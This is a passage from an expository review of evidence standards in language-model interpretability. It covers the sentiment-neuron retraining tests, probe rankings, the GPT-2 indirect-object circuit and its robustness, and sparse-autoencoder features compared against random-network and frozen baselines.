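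The small gap is weak evidence that only this neuron carries the information, because adding other neurons that carry the same information would hardly improve the classifier. The L1 penalty also tends to hide such duplicates. Suppose two neurons both track sentiment perfectly, but the first varies over a range 10% wider. The classifier needs a smaller weight on the first neuron to produce the same output, so the penalty is lowest when the first gets all the weight and the second gets none.

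Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested for duplicates by removing the neuron and retraining the classifier. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Neurons available to the classifier | Film sentences (SST) | Short film reviews | Amazon reviews | Full film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
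| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by less than 0.7 points on three datasets and slightly raised it on the fourth. On every dataset, the other 4,095 neurons were more accurate than the sentiment neuron alone. The original claim was based on IMDB, where the sentiment neuron alone came within 0.8 points of all 4,096 neurons, but it was at least 3 points less accurate than the full set on the other three datasets.

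Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the film sentences, each using 100 neurons drawn at random. Most were more accurate than the sentiment neuron alone, which fell in the lower tail of the results. Only about 2.4% of such draws would include the sentiment neuron, so its presence cannot explain this. But the test compares one neuron with a hundred, and most neurons predict sentiment poorly on their own, so the sentiment neuron is still unusually informative for a single unit. It was also not an accident of one training run. Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the model, as did the company NVIDIA, and each retraining produced a similar neuron with positive and negative reversed.

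These tests removed the neuron from the classifier but left the language model unchanged. They show that sentiment can be read from other neurons, but not whether the model would write differently without this one. Radford and colleagues' experiment that fixed the neuron's value is better evidence that the model uses it.

*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* found that, in a range of later models, a single direction captures most of the information about sentiment, and that intervening on that direction changes the models' behaviour. Such a direction can involve many neurons, so a search restricted to single neurons will tend to find the one most closely aligned with it.

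The accuracy figures also depend on when researchers read the neurons. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of each film sentence, the accuracy of the classifier using all the neurons fell from 92% to 52%. One added word had little effect on full-length IMDB reviews because they are longer, but ten added words lowered accuracy similarly. The classifier was much more robust when it used each neuron's average over the whole text instead of its final value, scoring 88% on the film sentences before the addition and 89% after it.

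### Ranking neurons with a probe

Researchers call a classifier of this kind a probe. They often use one to rank the neurons in a layer by how much each contributes to predicting a property, such as a word's tense. They then train a probe on only the highest-ranked neurons and treat its accuracy as a measure of how good the ranking is.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, argue that a probe's accuracy on the chosen neurons depends both on how informative those neurons are and on how well the probe can use them. A good probe can therefore score well even with a bad ranking of neurons.

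They separated the two by testing each of two probes with three rankings, the same rankings in reverse, and a random order. The linear ranking uses the weights of a linear probe. The Gaussian ranking starts with the single most useful neuron and repeatedly adds the one that helps most, using a probe that assumes each neuron's values follow a bell curve. The third ranking, which Antverg and Belinkov introduced, is called Probeless because it requires no training. For a property with two values, such as past and present tense, it ranks neuron *i* by

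$$r_i = |\,q_i(\text{past}) - q_i(\text{present})\,|$$

where *q_i* is the neuron's average activation on words with that value. A neuron that averages 0.9 on past-tense words and 0.2 on present-tense words scores 0.7.

The main tests used a multilingual version of BERT and covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In almost half of them, probes did better with the top-ranked neurons than with random ones, and better with random ones than with the lowest-ranked, as one would hope. In the rest, the choice of probe sometimes mattered more than the choice of neurons. In some combinations, the Gaussian probe did better with random neurons, or even with those ranked worst, than the linear probe did with the neurons it ranked highest. In others, the linear probe had the same advantage over the Gaussian one.

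One reason is that the Gaussian probe is better at memorising. Antverg and Belinkov compared each probe's accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on labels assigned to words at random, which a probe can learn only by memorising words. Except with small sets of neurons, the gap between the two accuracies was narrower for the Gaussian probe, so less of its success reflected grammar. When it had only a few neurons, the linear probe also did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. To compare rankings fairly, a researcher has to test every ranking with the same probe and include random neurons as a baseline.

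Randomly chosen neurons can predict a task almost as well as neurons selected for it. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023), Fan, Dalvi and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier to recognise parts of speech from different sets of BERT's neurons. With 30 neurons, it was right 81% of the time for a random set and 91% to 95% for the top neurons of four ranking methods. With 100 neurons, the random set reached 92% and the others 95% to 98%. An accuracy of 95% from the top 100 neurons is therefore weak evidence on its own that those neurons are specialised, since a random 100 out of 768 come within three points.

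Fan and colleagues mainly asked whether different methods choose the same neurons. They compared the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons from six methods, including Probeless, the Gaussian ranking and three linear probes with different penalties. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, as van der Ben and colleagues did for top-ten features.

Only the best-matching pairs of methods share over 60% of their top neurons, although the paper's summary reports this figure without that limit. Probeless overlapped by up to 66% with a linear probe that combines two penalties, and that probe overlapped by up to 64% with one that uses only the L1 penalty. On BERT, each method's average overlap with the others ranged from 0.09 for the Gaussian ranking to 0.27 for Probeless, compared with 0.02 for random lists. For two lists of 50 neurons, an overlap of 0.27 means about 21 in common. That is far more than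 chance, but switching methods would still replace over half of the list.

Fan and colleagues treat agreement between methods as a sign that a neuron matters, but they acknowledge that several similar methods could outvote a better one. Similarity probably contributed to the 64% overlap, since both probes use an L1 penalty. The overlap with Probeless is more informative because Probeless works quite differently.

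Even complete agreement would only show where a property can be read, and Antverg and Belinkov found that the model may use other neurons. They changed the values of selected neurons inside the model and checked whether its predicted words changed. Setting neurons to zero did little: in most combinations, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in the second layer without affecting the output. They then tried moving each selected neuron from its average for one value of the property towards its average for another:

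$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha_i\,\big(q_i(\text{new}) - q_i(\text{old})\big)$$

where *h_i* is the neuron's activation and α_i is larger for neurons nearer the top of the ranking. For grammatical gender in Spanish, shifting the 50 neurons that Probeless ranked highest in the second layer turned 37% of the predicted words into the same word with a different gender. Zeroing the same 50 neurons produced no such changes, so a researcher who had tried only zeroing would have concluded that they were unimportant.

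Probeless usually scored lower than the other two rankings when they were evaluated with a probe. But in most of the intervention tests on multilingual BERT, it changed more words in the intended way, using fewer neurons. The neurons that best predict a property may therefore be the wrong ones to modify when trying to change it, which also matters when selecting features for steering.

### The indirect-object circuit

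Researchers who study circuits usually select components by intervention from the start. The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how the language model GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

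The prompts came from 15 templates, each with two people and a second clause in which one gives or says something to the other. The names came from a list of 100, and the templates covered both orders of the names in the first clause. The logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the other name, averaged 3.56 across the prompts. The model scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

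To find the responsible components, they ran the model on an ordinary prompt but replaced the output of one attention head with its output on a prompt containing three unrelated names. They let the replacement affect only a chosen later part of the model and measured how much the logit difference changed. They first looked for heads that directly affect the final output, then for heads that affect those, and so on back towards the input.

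The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In the example, some heads detect that "John" has appeared before, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a third group, the name movers, copies "Mary" to the output. The circuit's boundary was partly a matter of judgment. When Wang and colleagues switched off the three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, using a minimum effect threshold of 2% that they describe as arbitrary.

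They tested the circuit's faithfulness by replacing the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average over prompts with three unrelated names. If *F(M)* is the average logit difference of the full model and *F(C)* is that of the circuit, then

$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} = \frac{3.56 - 0.46}{3.56} \approx 0.87$$

so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. The figure does not mean that 26 heads can do the task by themselves. GPT-2 also has a layer of neurons after each layer of attention, and the team left all of these running. Without the ones after the first layer, the model cannot do the task.

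The choice of measure affects which heads enter the circuit. A head that raises the scores of both names by 2 leaves the logit difference unchanged, so this search would miss it, even if it is the reason the model writes a name at all. GPT-2 gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%, and most of the rest went to words other than the two names. The circuit is a better explanation of how the model chooses between the two names than of why it writes a name.

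Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was complete. They removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared how well each still did the task. A large gap would mean that the circuit was missing parts the model uses. The gap was small for random sets of heads and for whole groups such as the name movers. But when they built sets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The random sets alone would have suggested that the circuit was complete. Wang and colleagues reported both results and acknowledged that the circuit fails the hardest tests.

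### The same circuit on altered prompts

The procedure of discarding the repeated name should fail if both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" after the introduction of John and Mary and before the part in which John gives something away. The model then favoured the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The circuit therefore helped the team predict a weakness. But the model was still right 77% of the time on prompts where the procedure leaves no name to output, so it must also be doing something else.

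Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on such prompts. The correct name appeared twice in one version and three times in another. They calculated faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so a perfect match is 1.

| Mentions of the correct name | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
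|---|---|---|---|
| One (original prompts) | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers test circuits. The original prompts repeat only the wrong name, so the circuit includes the path from that name's second mention to the heads that detect repetition, but no equivalent path for the correct name. The test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, so on the new prompts these heads can detect that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is. This steers the circuit towards "Mary" every time. In the full model, one of the heads that steer attention away from repeated names divides its attention between the second mentions of both names.

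The selection of heads held up much better than the faithfulness score. When the team searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the same heads, and 92% and 85% of the connections overlapped with the original circuit. The added connections came from the extra words. The 26 heads therefore seem to describe well where GPT-2 does this task, at least for prompts that differ by a sentence or two, but the original account of what the heads do with repeated names was too simple.

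The same heads can also do the task in different ways. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt instead of one for the average prompt, and identified the signals that lead each head to attend to a particular token. The circuits fell into distinct clusters, which depended mostly on the order of the two names in GPT-2 and on details of the wording in Pythia-160M, another small model. Heads received different signals in different clusters, which suggests that the model can identify the right name in more than one way. When the team translated the task into other languages, the models again reused components, but the signals between them were often specific to the language.

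Wang and colleagues' prompts included both orders of the names, so their averages combined prompts that GPT-2 handles differently. An average circuit is still useful for finding the heads involved, but it may not describe the computation on any single prompt.

### Resampling the prompts and changing the settings

Finding a circuit by hand is slow, so many researchers now use programs that score every connection in the model and keep the highest-scoring ones. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues measured how much the resulting circuits vary, using GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, one of them trained to follow instructions.

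In their main test, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so each dataset repeated some prompts and omitted others. This technique, called the bootstrap, estimates how much a result depends on the particular prompts in the sample. They also paraphrased the prompts and generated new ones from the same or similar templates. The table gives the average Jaccard index between the connections in two circuits for the indirect-object task.

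| Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2, instruction-tuned | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

GPT-2's circuits had about 20 connections. At that size, a value of 0.67 means two circuits share 16 connections and each has four that the other lacks. Across all models and tasks, the averages were 0.56 for the bootstrap, 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

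The low values for Llama are harder to interpret because the bootstrap circuits were poor. They gave a different answer from the full model on about two thirds of the prompts, compared with 15% to 22% for circuits from new datasets. Resampling alone should not make circuits that much worse, so the two tests probably differed in other ways. High overlap can also mislead. GPT-2's circuits for matching verbs to singular or plural subjects had a perfect overlap of 1.00, but under the same settings the circuit was a single connection.

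On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, three versions of one search method, each with different settings, found the same 20 connections. A related method found a circuit of five connections, only one of which was among those 20. The two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 11% and 10% of prompts. The result was similar for the instruction-tuned Llama on a task that asks for a year later than the one in the prompt. Two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three, with error rates of 20% and 19%. Part of the mismatch comes from size, since the overlap could not exceed 10/28, or 0.36, even if the larger circuit contained the smaller one. But more than one circuit can match the model's behaviour about equally well.

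Some of the variation comes from the model. For GPT-2, Méloux and colleagues also measured the exact effect of each connection on each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect, so a connection that matters a lot for one prompt may matter little for another. In many cases, this relative variation more than doubled with the fast approximation that most programs use. Using more prompts would make the average more stable, but each connection's importance would still vary from prompt to prompt.

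They suggest that researchers report overlap under at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively propose a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. GPT-2's automatically discovered indirect-object circuit would fall below that. The result doesn't apply directly to Wang and colleagues' circuit, which they found by a different method and described mainly in terms of heads. The altered prompts showed that the set of heads can stay the same while the connections change.

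### The prompts that did not become case studies

Researchers also choose which tasks and prompts to write about, and their papers seldom report how many others were tried. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It studies Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, diagrams that show which features contributed to an output token and how they influenced one another. In one case, the model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph shows features related to Texas contributing to the answer, "Austin".

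The team described its published examples as success cases, in which it had learned something interesting, and reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. Without that figure, a reader could not tell how often the method works, because ten convincing case studies could come from ten attempts or from a thousand.

The denominator is the set of prompts the researchers chose to try, which was not a random sample of what people ask Claude. The team noted that the method has more trouble with long prompts and with reasoning that does not come down to a single token. Suppose a team tries 80 short prompts and 20 long ones, and succeeds on 24 short and one long, for a success rate of 25%. If four fifths of everyday prompts are long, the expected rate on everyday prompts is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. "Satisfying" is also the team's own judgment,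 and the team cautioned that even its successful graphs capture a small fraction of what the model is doing.

Franco and colleagues reported interpretable signals as a percentage of a clearly defined total, which includes the signals nobody could explain. They randomly sampled 100 indirect-object prompts, traced every signal in the resulting circuits, and had a language model describe each one. By their test, 63% of 13,406 signals in GPT-2 were interpretable, along with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2. The test was fairly lenient, since a description only had to fit a signal's strongest examples more often than random text, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. The percentages also cover only one task.

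### Claims about a task and its prompts

When researchers select a unit for a task, their findings support claims about that task on prompts like the ones they used. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that ablating a circuit can show that it affects behaviour on the evaluated prompts, but not that it is the only possible source of that behaviour. A probe supports a weaker claim, because it shows only that information is present.

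The evidence on the indirect-object circuit supports the claim that 26 attention heads, with the rest of each layer intact, recover 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the correct name on prompts from 15 templates. Nainani and colleagues' new searches support the same list of heads, but not the 87% figure, for prompts that repeat both names. Extending the claim to indirect objects in general would require testing sentences with other verbs and structures, and extending it to other models would require testing those too.

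A researcher who claims that the selected units are special also has to compare them with others. Donnelly and Roegiest made a simple comparison of this kind using random sets of 100 neurons. The sentiment neuron had passed its original test with 92% accuracy, and only the comparison showed how much of the same information was available in other neurons.

Selecting units for their role in one task gives little information about what they do on other inputs. Two of the main heads in the indirect-object circuit are induction heads, which other researchers had already identified by how they help a model continue repeated text. In this circuit, their output marks the position of the repeated name so that later heads can avoid it. A researcher who had seen these heads only on indirect-object prompts would probably have labelled them detectors of repeated names.

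## Showcase features and random features in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces thousands or millions of features without reference to any task. Researchers can show a few clear features, rate a random sample, or do both. Anthropic did both in two well-known papers, using each kind of sample to support different claims. Later experiments found that even a random sample can make an SAE look too good, because features from networks or dictionaries that have learned much less can score nearly as well.

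### Arabic script and the typical feature

Bricken and colleagues studied in detail four features of their one-layer model that they described as "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". These respond to Arabic script, Hebrew text, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A program can recognise Arabic letters by their character codes, so the team could check the Arabic feature on 40 million tokens without reading them. Writing such a program for a feature about fantasy games would be much harder.

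Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Ablating the feature makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron is equivalent to the feature, and the one with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The team used these case studies as an existence proof that an SAE can find meaningful units that someone studying single neurons would miss.

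The claim about typical features rests on a random sample of features and neurons. One author rated them out of 14 without knowing which were which: 3 points for confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fit it, 3 for how well the unit's effects on the output fit it, and 3 for how specific it was. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis. With 162 units in the sample, a gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the scores depend on one person's judgment.

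Automated tests gave the same result. In one, Claude read a description of a unit and judged which of 100 output tokens the unit would make more likely. The unit did promote half of these tokens, and the rest were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The Golden Gate Bridge and 100 random features

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They first presented four features with straightforward interpretations: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. They wrote that these were not meant to be representative, only to show that interpretable features exist.

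For each of the four features, another Claude model rated how well about 1,000 activating texts matched the proposed interpretation, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Texts that activated the feature strongly fit the interpretation well, but the fit was worse at weaker activations. When the team raised the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

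The team again based the broader claim on random samples, inspecting 50 features and 50 neurons by hand and scoring 100 of each automatically. The features were significantly more interpretable on average, while the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts. The team also checked whether the SAE had merely rediscovered neurons. In a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

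A percentage estimated from a random sample of 100 features has a margin of error of at most about 10 points, whether the dictionary has ten thousand features or ten million. The choice of comparison is a bigger limitation than the sample size. Templeton and colleagues had deferred "strong claims (such as most features being interpretable)" to this part of the paper, but the test shows only that features are easier to interpret than neurons. That is a low bar if neurons in Claude resemble those in the one-layer model, where the median score was zero.

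### How researchers find a showcase feature

34 million features are too many to read through, so Templeton and colleagues mostly searched with prompts. They ran the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" through the model and looked at the features most active on the last word. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active, followed by features for the word "bridge" in several languages and for phrases containing "Golden Gate". For other concepts, they used sets of prompts and kept only the features that were active on every relevant prompt and inactive on unrelated ones.

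The result of such a search depends on how researchers rank the features. In one example, Claude had to complete "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" with "Sacramento". Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects. A feature for Bryant's team, the Los Angeles Lakers, had one of the five largest effects but ranked 70th by activity. Of the ten features with the largest estimated effects on the answer, eight were among the ten with the largest ablation effects.

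The team called this example "somewhat cherry-picked". For some other prompts, the same method found mainly features related to the prompt's words or the answer, with no interesting steps in between.

By 2024, SAE researchers knew the problem of selective examples well enough to joke about it. An April Fools' post that year presented a small sample of features as proof that SAEs reveal meaningful structure. One feature supposedly responded to events that *The Simpsons* had predicted, and another had activation strengths that could be read as Morse code. The authors also "explained" an unclear DNA feature by showing more and more of the surrounding text until they could attribute it to Japanese rats. The joke relies on readers recognising these practices, but it doesn't show how common they were.

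### Features from networks with random weights

Comparing an SAE with neurons is the right way to test whether it improves on them, but it can't show whether the SAE's features reflect anything the model learned, because the text has structure of its own. An SAE could find a feature for the word "file" just because "file" is a common word.

Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices and training an SAE on the result. In an appendix, they report that the shuffled model's features had a higher median automated score than the trained model's. Many of the shuffled model's features responded to a single token, which makes a feature very easy to describe. Among the remaining features, the trained model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as badly as neurons. Human ratings also favoured the trained model, partly because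 they covered each feature's effects on the output, which make no sense in a shuffled model.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a larger test on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

- one with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance
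- one with the same replacement, except that it kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and the final matrix that produces the output
- the model as it was before any training
- a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token occurred

They trained SAEs on several layers of each version, drew 100 features at random from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing. The randomised models' scores were much closer to the trained model's than to the control's, which were near chance. The trained and randomised versions' scores largely overlapped for the largest model, but the randomised versions scored noticeably lower for the smallest.

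These samples were random, so hand-picking cannot explain the high scores. Someone who tested only the trained models would have fairly estimated how easy their features are to describe, but might have wrongly attributed all of that ease to training.

### Why random networks give interpretable features

Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve structure that is already in its input. Suppose that an input vector *x* is a sum of a few directions from a large set. Let the columns of a matrix *D* be those directions and let *z* list how strongly each one is present, with most entries zero. If a layer multiplies the input by a random matrix *W*, the result is

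$$x = Dz \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The list *z* stays the same when the directions change. If one entry of *z* was active only on the word "file", one of the new directions is also active only on "file", and an SAE can find it. This explanation is incomplete because real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In small simulations, random networks sometimes made their inputs look sparser, and the team did not determine whether this effect matters more than the sparsity already present in the inputs.

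The control fits this explanation. It used trained weights but gave the same token a different vector each time, so its SAEs had no consistent token vectors to find. A consistent vector for each token therefore seems to be enough for a fairly high score, even if the rest of the network is random.

### What separates trained networks from random ones

If random networks mainly produce features for single words, a measure of how many different tokens a feature responds to should distinguish them from trained ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy. Let *p_t* be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token *t*, counted over its strongest examples. Then

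$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds only to "file" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, because the control's meaningless features had high entropy too. A feature with both high entropy and a high interpretability score is more promising, because a single description then correctly covers many different words. Heap and colleagues call their measure preliminary. They also stress that they do not rule out that SAEs learn more from trained models than from random ones, and claim only that average scores fail to show the difference.

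A feature's effects on the output also help distinguish trained models from random ones. In the one-layer experiment, Claude's median accuracy at predicting which tokens a feature promotes was 74% for the trained model and 50%, the same as guessing, for the shuffled one. The type of data also matters. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess models in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the data the way many words are, so a random network would have less existing structure to pass on.

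### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model as it was and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Their main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. Besides ordinary SAEs, the team trained three restricted versions:

- a frozen decoder, in which the features' directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns normally
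- a soft-frozen decoder, in which each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point
- a frozen encoder, in which the weights that determine when a feature responds are random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder can learn

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

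To measure interpretability, the team scored 200 randomly chosen live features much as SAEBench does, using 100 texts per feature, half of which activated it. For probing, the team chose the one feature that best separated examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other examples, and tested how well a classifier did with that feature alone. For editing, the team trained a program to choose which feature values to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language spoken there.

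In the paper's main comparison, the restricted dictionaries scored close to fully trained ones on all three measures. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing.

These figures fit some of the three versions better than others. Editing scores were only 0.57 to 0.62 with a frozen decoder, so the 0.73 must come from the soft-frozen version. The versions also differed in explained variance, the share of the variation in the model's activations that an SAE reconstructs. It was 0.85 for one fully trained design and 0.79 with a soft-frozen decoder, but only 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

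### How random the baselines are

All three versions can draw on what the language model learned, because their inputs are the trained model's activations. Even a random direction in such a model can seem meaningful, as annotators found with BERT. A high score for a restricted dictionary therefore suggests that an SAE can score well without learning much structure of its own, not that the model's activations lack structure.

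The decoder versions also keep a fully trained encoder. Interpretability scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, so training can still shape much of what the scores measure when the decoder is frozen. Freezing the encoder tests interpretability more directly, and the restricted features did clearly worse in that test.

Soft-frozen directions are less random than the name suggests. A direction *d* that has moved as far as the rule allows from its random start *r* can be written as

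$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where *u* is any direction at right angles to *r*, and all three have length 1. Training can choose *u* freely, so the feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with something the model really represents. Gemma's activation vectors have 2,304 coordinates, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

Korznikov and colleagues have a reasonable answer to this objection. They introduced the soft-frozen version because they noticed that directions in ordinary SAEs also stay close to their random starting points while the reconstruction error falls quickly. If they are right, the soft-frozen version resembles normal training, and its high scores are a reason to doubt how much the directions of ordinary SAEs mean. But that resemblance also makes it a poor stand-in for a dictionary that has learned nothing. The fully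 frozen versions are better stand-ins, and they fall well short on reconstruction and editing.

Partly frozen SAEs do about as well on probing as fully trained ones. In one comparison, the SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained SAE, and the one with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. Choosing the best of 73,728 features makes this test easy, since some of them are likely to track a given concept by chance. A high score for the best feature is therefore weak evidence about the rest, as it is when features are showcased for their high scores.

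The team presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Clearly beating the restricted versions would be better evidence that an SAE had learned meaningful features than a high score alone.

### Concepts that have no feature

Comparison groups help researchers interpret a random sample of features from an SAE's dictionary. But the dictionary contains only the features the SAE found, and it leaves out some of the concepts the model represents. Neither random sampling nor comparison groups can reveal the missing concepts.

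Templeton and colleagues looked for such gaps by naming a concept in a prompt and taking the five features most active on the last token. A person then judged from automatic descriptions whether any of the five specifically represented the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary.

They then repeated the search for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Concepts whose names appeared more often in text like the SAE's training data were more likely to have a feature. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, but 65% were dead, leaving about 12 million. A concept therefore needed to appear about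 once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

The team thought its dictionaries were quite likely orders of magnitude too small to contain all of the model's features, even for that one layer. But a missing feature does not always mean the SAE has lost the information. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City without a dedicated feature for it.

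### Why frequent and strong features come first

An SAE learns mainly by reducing the squared error of its reconstruction. If a concept is active on a small share *p* of tokens, with strength *a*, and is unrelated to other concepts, it adds roughly

$$p\,a^2$$

to the variance of the model's activations. That is also about how much error the SAE can remove by giving the concept its own feature. A concept with strength 2 that appears once in 1,000 tokens adds 0.004. One that is just as strong but appears once in 100,000 tokens adds 0.00004, so a dictionary with limited space will tend to leave it out.

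Korznikov and colleagues tested the effect of frequency on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point a sum of about 20 of them. Some directions were active thousands of times more often than others. They trained four SAE designs, giving each the correct dictionary size and average number of active features.

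All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. With the frequencies the team used, the top 9% of directions account for about 59% of all activations, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while missing most of the true directions. Explained variance also didn't distinguish TopK from the other designs, even though TopK recovered about five times as many directions.

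Even when every direction was equally common, only TopK recovered most of them (99.9%). The other three designs recovered almost none, though they still explained about 67% of the variance. These percentages may not carry over to real models. The artificial data was much more crowded, with 20 active directions in 100 dimensions, whereas the team's SAEs for Gemma typically used about 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions. But the artificial directions were active independently of one another, and the team expects the correlations in real data to make recovery harder.

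The strength *a* can also be misleading, because it may not match a concept's importance to the model. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent facts about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly, so both mattered equally to the output.

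The easy fact nevertheless accounted for far more of the variance in the layer before the output. On a plot of the two directions with the most variance, the inputs formed two clusters according to the easy fact, and the hard fact had no visible effect. Someone who saw only that plot would have thought the network was doing something much simpler than it was.

Teaching the networks the hard fact first narrowed the gap. Part of the remaining gap arose because a network can compute a hard fact from its inputs in several ways, which spreads the fact's variance over several patterns. When Lampinen and colleagues counted all those patterns and also taught the hard fact first, the gap disappeared. They found similar preferences for simple, early-learned and common facts in other types of network, though some combinations of network, training method and task weakened or reversed these preferences.

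These experiments did not use SAEs, but an SAE trained on such a network would reduce its training loss more by representing the easy fact than the hard one. If language models have the same bias, the concepts missing from a dictionary will tend to be complex as well as rare, and may include some that the model depends on heavily.

Failing to find a feature is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had no features for two fifths of London's boroughs, even though the model had information about them.

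## Counting every feature equally or by how often it fires

A random draw from an SAE's dictionary gives every feature the same chance of selection, whether it fires on half of all tokens or on one in a million. Looking up the features active on a typed sentence turns up frequent features far more often than rare ones. The same SAE can look good in one sample and poor in the other. In a 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed that the features active on an arbitrary sentence do not seem to have crisp explanations. They recommended that researchers also report an average score that accounts for frequency.

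### The average feature and the average active feature

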